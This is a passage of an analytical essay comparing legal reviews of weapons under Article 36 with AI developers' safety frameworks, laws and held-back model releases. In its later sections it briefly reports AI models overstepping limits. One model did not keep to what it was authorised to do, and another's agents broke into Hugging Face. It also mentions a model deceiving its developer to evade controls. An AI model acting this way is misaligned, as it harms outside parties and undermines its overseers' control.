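Jevglevskaja lists 22 states that had not joined the Protocol. Two of them (about 9%), the United States and Israel, are known to review weapons, compared with about 10% of parties. On these figures, joining the treaty makes almost no difference to whether a state reviews its weapons.

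The comparison is rough, because one more reviewer among the 22 would raise their rate to almost 14%. It also does not rule out that the treaty had an effect, since some parties may have started reviews because they joined. But a state can keep up reviews without a treaty duty. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, before the Protocol existed. Israel told other governments in 2016 that legal reviews were the best way for a state to ensure that it used only lawful weapons.

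Both countries have practical reasons to review new weapons that don't depend on Article 36. Both are bound by other rules on weapons, so an army that skipped the review could waste money on a weapon it couldn't lawfully use. Its commanders could face accusations of war crimes, and its allies might refuse to fight beside it.

Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are also on Jevglevskaja's list of non-parties and have large armed forces, but nobody has reported that they review their weapons. They may do so in secret. If they don't, military interest can keep a state reviewing its weapons but isn't always enough to make it start.

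Whether customary law obliges every state to review its weapons remains disputed, partly because few states are known to do so. When nearly all states have joined a treaty, few remain outside it to show what states would do without it, a difficulty that lawyers call the Baxter paradox. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom. Buchan adds that this argument is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule, but here that depends on his disputed reading of the St Petersburg Declaration. He also sees obstacles, because most parties probably don't carry out reviews and neither of the two non-parties that do has accepted that it must. Israel praises reviews but doesn't call them a duty. A customary duty as broad as Article 36 therefore looks doubtful. Buchan's narrower duty, which rests on the obligation to ensure respect for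 humanitarian law, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many states carry out reviews.

### Counts of developers

By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments and 12 had published a safety framework, according to METR. The 12 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. If all 12 were signatories, as METR's account suggests, eight signatories had no published framework 19 months after the summit.

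Most of the 12 are American, with one each from Canada (Cohere), South Korea (Naver) and the United Arab Emirates (G42). None is Chinese.

The documents also differ a good deal. METR looked for nine elements in each:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
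| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all nine. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds. Either 12 or six developers therefore have a framework, depending on whether a framework must have all nine.

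METR counted eight developers with conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, reports that four of them (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. The index doesn't cover the other four, which are G42, Magic, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

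The index grades nine leading developers, including three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral. The risk assessment grade is based on the tests each company has run on its current flagship models, not on its promises.

| Developer | Published a framework by June 2026 | Grade for risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
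| Meta | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D− |
| Mistral | Not a full one | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Z.ai | No | F |

Five of the nine developers had a published framework, and the same five got a grade above F. This match is limited evidence of effective review, because a framework may not affect release decisions. xAI's framework sets thresholds, but the institute found no procedure connecting a breach of them to a decision about release. Similarly, a count of reviewing states would include a state whose procurement office never read its lawyers' opinions.

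The institute is an advocacy group, but seven outside experts set the grades, and the final grade is the average of theirs. They work from public material and the companies' answers to a survey, which Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return. A company that tests its models thoroughly but keeps the results private could therefore get the same F as one that runs no tests, so the figures for developers, like those for states, are minimums.

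The index also says that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment. They follow government rules instead of publishing their own, an approach the institute criticises as passive. A count of published frameworks doesn't capture any checks those rules require. Where the rules cover catastrophic risks, such checks would resemble a weapons review in one respect, because the company would not be choosing its own standard. But without a published procedure, an outsider can't tell which dangers the companies look for.

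The four companies with the lowest grades for risk assessment, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, all release models whose weights anyone can download. Review before release matters more for such models because the developer can't recall them.

There seems to be no similar count of developers that publish test results with each model release. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed results for their main models in September 2026, and Meta has promised a report. Despite the F, the index credits Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against people's intentions. So whether a company has a framework may not indicate how much it publishes.

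METR's total of 12 appears to be the latest count for the industry as a whole. Any later count would measure something different, because publishing a framework was voluntary in 2024 and California now requires it of large developers. A new framework might therefore reflect legal compliance rather than a company's choice.

### Why the two rates are hard to compare

Twelve of 20 Seoul signatories is 60%, while 18 of 174 parties is about 10%. These percentages don't measure how conscientious AI companies are compared with governments.

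Nearly every state buys weapons, but only a few companies build frontier models. The Seoul agreement was largely about publishing a framework, so a company that didn't want one had little reason to sign. But a state that joins the Protocol accepts many rules about how to fight, and may give little thought to Article 36.

Secrecy also affects the two counts differently. A company's framework counts only if it is published, so METR can find nearly all of them, whereas a state can review every weapon it buys without telling anyone. An unknown share of the gap between 60% and 10% therefore comes from differences in how visible the procedures are.

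The effects of a single missing review can also vary widely. A small state that fails to review a new rifle mostly endangers the people its army fights, but if a leading developer publishes a model's weights without reviewing the model, people everywhere can use it. The share of widely used models that have been reviewed would therefore be a better measure than the share of companies with a framework. The equivalent for weapons would be the share of weapons in service that have been reviewed. Neither figure seems to exist.

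The weapons record shows that a duty can remain law for almost 50 years without evidence that most states fulfil it. An international Red Cross conference called for rigorous reviews in 2003, and a later conference of states on conventional weapons urged governments to carry them out. Jevglevskaja, who attended talks on autonomous weapons in March 2019, noticed that delegates mentioned Article 36 so often that a newcomer might think most of their governments conscientiously reviewed weapons.

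Nobody has tried monitoring, so there is no evidence that it would have raised the number. The Seoul commitments are a partial comparison. They had no penalties either, but anyone could see which companies had not published a framework, and 12 companies had one within 19 months. Three of those frameworks lacked thresholds, and four of the companies later weakened their promises to pause, so public attention did more to get frameworks published than to keep them strict. States could at least match the companies in publishing something, with little effort. A defence ministry could publish a one-page statement each year naming its reviewing office and saying whether that office had reviewed every new type of weapon the ministry bought, without identifying any of the weapons.

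## What happens when a review is failed, skipped or wrong

There is little public evidence that states' legal reviews have ever stopped a weapon, and counting the states that conduct reviews doesn't show whether they have. AI developers appear to have a better record, because some have openly held back named models. But when a model fails a review, its developer can also change the rule it failed.

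### Whether reviews have stopped any weapons

The campaign group Article 36 wrote in 2016 that there was little evidence that national reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. It based this on a 2012 article by Rappert, Moyes and colleagues. The ICRC recommends that a state consider telling others when a weapon fails its review, but Article 36 found no evidence that any state had done so.

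McClelland was well placed to give an example, since his post when he wrote involved legal reviews of the British armed forces' land equipment. His article explains in detail how reviews work but doesn't name a weapon that one blocked or altered, perhaps because a serving officer wasn't free to say more. He writes that countries that carry out reviews feel their impact keenly, and he takes this as a measure of success. Readers can't test that claim, and it comes from someone whose job was to write the reviews.

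The Dutch commission's statement that it attaches conditions to nearly all its approvals is better evidence, because it shows that reviewers intervene often. But a condition could be anything from an extra line in a training manual to a ban on using the weapon in towns, so we can't tell from the statement how much the reviewers change.

Reviews can also change weapons without leaving a public trace. McClelland wants lawyers involved early so that a project team can plan for costly alterations. Suppose a lawyer tells a design team in its first month that its new shell would injure people mainly with plastic fragments, which X-rays can't detect. The team switches to steel, and the finished shell passes. The lawyer would have prevented an unlawful weapon, but nobody would list the shell as blocked, so the public record would look much the same as if reviewers never objected to anything.

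Reviewers have probably rarely rejected finished weapons. If they had done so often, a few manufacturers would presumably have complained in public over nearly fifty years.

A weapon can pass a legal review and still prove unacceptable to governments. In one published review, a 1988 memorandum titled *The Use of Lasers as Antipersonnel Weapons*, US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers would be lawful. Seven years later, states agreed a new treaty, a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The lawyers may still have described the law of 1988 correctly.

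### The ICRC's attempt at a fixed test

A weapon that no treaty bans by name can fail only under the general rules, and these leave the reviewer a lot of room. In the 1990s, the ICRC tried to make the rule against unnecessary suffering more exact. McClelland describes the result, the SIrUS Project, which took its name from the words "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Using data from ICRC hospitals, the project proposed that a weapon should count as causing such injury if its design led to any of the following:

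- a specific disease, an abnormal physical or psychological state, or a specific permanent disability or disfigurement;
- the deaths of more than 25% of victims on the battlefield, or more than 5% in hospital;
- wounds of Grade 3 on the Red Cross scale;
- injuries for which doctors have no well-recognised and proven treatment.

Government experts discussed the proposal in Switzerland in January 2001. Some criticised the medical data, but the greater concern was that the test left out military necessity. McClelland agreed, writing that the test provided "only half the equation".

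The objection states the law correctly. The rule forbids *unnecessary* suffering, so a reviewer has to ask what the suffering is for. But without a fixed limit, an army can defend a very harmful weapon by claiming a large enough military advantage, and its own procurement system estimates that advantage. McClelland describes how analysts use computer models to compare the new weapon with the one it would replace in a series of simulated battles, and he warns reviewers to check that the models use validated data and current tactics.

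Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks resemble the SIrUS criteria in that both describe a dangerous property without regard to how useful the product is. AI developers voluntarily adopted this approach, which governments rejected for weapons. Developers may have found it easier to accept because most frameworks let a model over the threshold go on sale with stronger safeguards.

### Who can overrule the reviewer

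Some weapons reviewers, like New Zealand's legal director, have a veto, while others only advise. McClelland thinks the difference depends largely on how each country's military brings legal questions into its decisions.

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a weapon would break the law, so a state that skips the review breaches it immediately. If a minister buys a weapon that the reviewers have found unlawful, the state has still met that requirement. The breach comes later, when soldiers use the weapon in a way that another rule forbids.

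Neither state would face an inspector. McClelland opposed any international agency to conduct or monitor reviews. He also doubted that publishing reviews could replace inspection, because a version safe to publish would leave out the evidence an auditor needed to judge the review.

Article 36 has no penalty of its own. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict that violates the treaty must pay compensation "if the case demands", but someone would first have to prove the violation, and the state holds the evidence. States must also prosecute individuals for the grave breaches listed in the Protocol, but failing to review a weapon isn't one of them. In practice, any penalty would probably follow an unlawful attack, after the weapon had already hurt people.

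Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic and the campaign group Article 36 looked for better arrangements in European and British rules on nuclear power, medicines, pesticides and less-lethal police weapons. In their early findings, they highlighted independent bodies that enforce compliance and clear political accountability for the outcome of a review. A state could adopt both without revealing a weapon's design to a foreign government. For example, it could let a security-cleared parliamentary committee ask why a minister had rejected the lawyers' advice.

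### Can national reviews settle the concerns about autonomous weapons?

Since the 2010s, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Some argued that weapons review was already a suitable tool, and in 2015 the United Kingdom described it as "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing".

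McClelland argued in 2003 that a weapon that attacks without a human decision isn't necessarily indiscriminate. Several sensors together may be able to distinguish military targets from other objects. An operator could watch remotely and switch the weapon off, or commanders could release it only where there are no civilian objects. A reviewer can examine each of these precautions.

Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023) defend reviews in *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, provided that states adapt the procedure. A soldier with an ordinary rifle has to tell a fighter from a civilian, so the reviewer can leave that question to training and orders. If a machine makes the distinction, the reviewer has to test how well it does so against the rules that would otherwise govern the soldier's choice. The paper also proposes continuing the review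 after the weapon enters service.

The campaign group Article 36 wants more and better reviews but thinks they can't settle how much human control a weapon needs, mainly because international law has no clear rule on it. Suppose two states review the same drone, which picks its own targets within a ten-kilometre square. One approves it because it rarely confuses a tank with a bus, and the other rejects it because no person decides on each attack. Both states may have reviewed it carefully, but they disagree about what the law requires.

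The group also objects to who would decide. Only the states considering a weapon would review it, and other governments, whose people might face it in war, would have no formal way to object. Within the reviewing states, a small team of lawyers would settle what the group sees as a political question about the future of warfare. Each approval could make the next one easier, so a state might move to fully autonomous warfare step by step without ever deciding whether it wanted to. The ICRC took a similar position in 2015, when it told states not to leave these questions "solely" to national reviews.

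Copeland and colleagues have a good answer to concerns about whether a particular machine can obey existing law. Under a treaty on human control, someone would still have to check each new weapon for compliance, and that check would be a weapons review. But the campaigners are right that this answer doesn't supply the missing rule on human control, because a reviewer who invented one would be making law for one country.

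They are less convincing when they argue that improving reviews would take effort away from reaching an agreement. They wrote that in April 2016. More than ten years later there is still no treaty, and better reviews could have done some good in the meantime.

### What the September 2026 text says about reviews

A UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report sets out elements of a possible international instrument but does not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

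A United Nations transcript, made by automatic speech recognition, records how Türkiye interpreted paragraph 37, on legal reviews, shortly before the group adopted the report. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that each state would conduct the reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". It read "must" in this and several other paragraphs as referring to duties that states already had, and denied that agreeing to the text meant accepting those duties as customary law. No delegation replied before the chair suspended the meeting.

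This was one government's reading, but the drafting also supports it. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said the day before that he had changed a nearby paragraph, probably the one on reviews judging by the numbering, to address "varying national obligations". He had also deleted an earlier paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties.

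In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that the draft presented its measures as additional to states' legal obligations, even though parties to the Protocol already had to review their weapons. It wanted the measures to become the basis for legal rules. Mexico told the experts that reviews were necessary, according to another United Nations transcript. But as Türkiye read the final text, a state outside the Protocol could accept it without taking on any new duty to review weapons.

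The group also removed material that would have helped reviewers. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version has no references to:

- design and development, when a reviewer can still ask for cheap changes;
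- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which could have given reviewers in different countries a common list of things to test.

A day before the report's adoption, Armenia had welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias. The report kept part of this idea. As the chair later explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, it still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. He had softened this requirement too. His revised draft asked only that it be possible to understand a system, because it is difficult to ensure that anyone actually does.

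### A definition based on capability

The same report may have widened what needs review. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the combination to be "functionally integrated".

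Aurel Sari explains the difference in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was not functionally integrated. The new wording is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a second may confirm what it is, and a program may pass the result to the closest weapon. The next attack may involve different sensors. Sari argues that equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might therefore count as part of a weapon system, and need an Article 36 review, merely because it *could* contribute to an attack. He adds that it isn't clear whether states intended this.

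The chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old. But he recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on what the system was designed for. The definition differs from the ICRC's test for a weapons review, which looks at normal or expected use. It is closer to the practice of AI developers, who test whether a model could help with a cyberattack even if they built it to write office software.

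A state that took Sari's broad reading literally might have to review much of its communications network. States are more likely to read the definition narrowly, and the chair called it a working characterisation. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiations.

### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch reports that 70 of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of its members. At a preparatory meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Austria warned against a "myriad of national approaches" and said that another round of discussion alone would not resolve the disputes.

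The CCW's Review Conference met in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

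The conference agreed to continue for two years. According to Anews, the experts may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. That is more than a mandate for further discussion, but it doesn't guarantee a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, noting that the month before, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

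Until at least 2028, a state that builds an autonomous weapon will probably have no dedicated treaty to review it against, so its lawyers will have to work from the general rules and their own government's view of human control.

### Models that developers have held back

The public knows the names of some products that AI developers have held back. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

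The same month, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

These cases are better evidence that a review can change what its own organisation does than anything in the public record on weapons. OpenAI's decision is the stronger of the two, because the company gave up a planned release of its newest model while its rivals were still selling theirs. Zuckerberg had a reason to publicise Meta's delay, since he was suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A delay is also milder than a refusal.

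Neither case shows how often developers release models despite bad results. Companies may announce a delay to show that they are careful, but they have little reason to announce that executives overruled the safety team. A developer that shelves a release also still has the model, which can cause harm without being released. OpenAI never intended to release Internal Model 1, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face.

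### When the developer changes the rule

The people who can overrule a developer's reviewers are usually its executives, like the two at Meta who approve releases. An executive who ignored a bad result would be in much the same position as a minister who buys a weapon against legal advice.

They could also rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

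Anthropic's reason was competition. If one careful company stops, the others carry on, and customers and researchers may move to them. The most capable models then come from developers that take fewer precautions, and the company that stopped has less influence over the industry. On this view, a pause by one company could leave the public no safer, or even less safe.

The argument is reasonable for a single company, but every developer in a close race can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The new condition is also weakest in a close race, when the danger may be greatest because companies have the least time to test. An agreement among competitors, or a law that applied to all of them, would remove much of the problem.

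States face the same pressure and sometimes give in to it. Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025 because it feared Russia, so its reviewers no longer have to apply that ban. A company can replace its whole framework in a day, but Lithuania had to give the other parties six months' notice and must still follow the general rules protecting civilians.

### What the law adds

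Governments have started to put developers' reviews on a legal footing. The table compares the main rules with Article 36.

| Rule | Who must review | Who checks | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Each state that has joined the Protocol | Nobody outside the state | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The state's emergency services office receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
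| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general bringing cases | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission, which can test a model itself | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
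| White House accord | The companies that signed | Outside auditors and a committee of each company's board | None |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. If the developer promises in its framework to test for biological weapons risks before every release and then skips a test, the attorney general can sue even if no one has been hurt. The developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

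The fines are small for companies of this size. California's law treats a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of revenue. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could face a European fine of up to $300 million.

Besides issuing fines, the European Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No international body has these powers over a state's missiles. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the Commission lacks the veto that a weapons reviewer has. A developer that misjudges its model can still put it on sale, and the Commission then has to find the mistake.

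### When a review turns out to be wrong

Under Article 36, a state that discovers a fault in an approved weapon doesn't have to tell anyone outside its government. The AI laws require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, which matters when only insiders know that a review was skipped.

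SB 53's definitions of a critical incident may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether the incident qualified.

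Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed an auditor who had failed its model would break only its word to the president. If the company had written the promise into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking the promise, unless it had already amended the framework to remove it.
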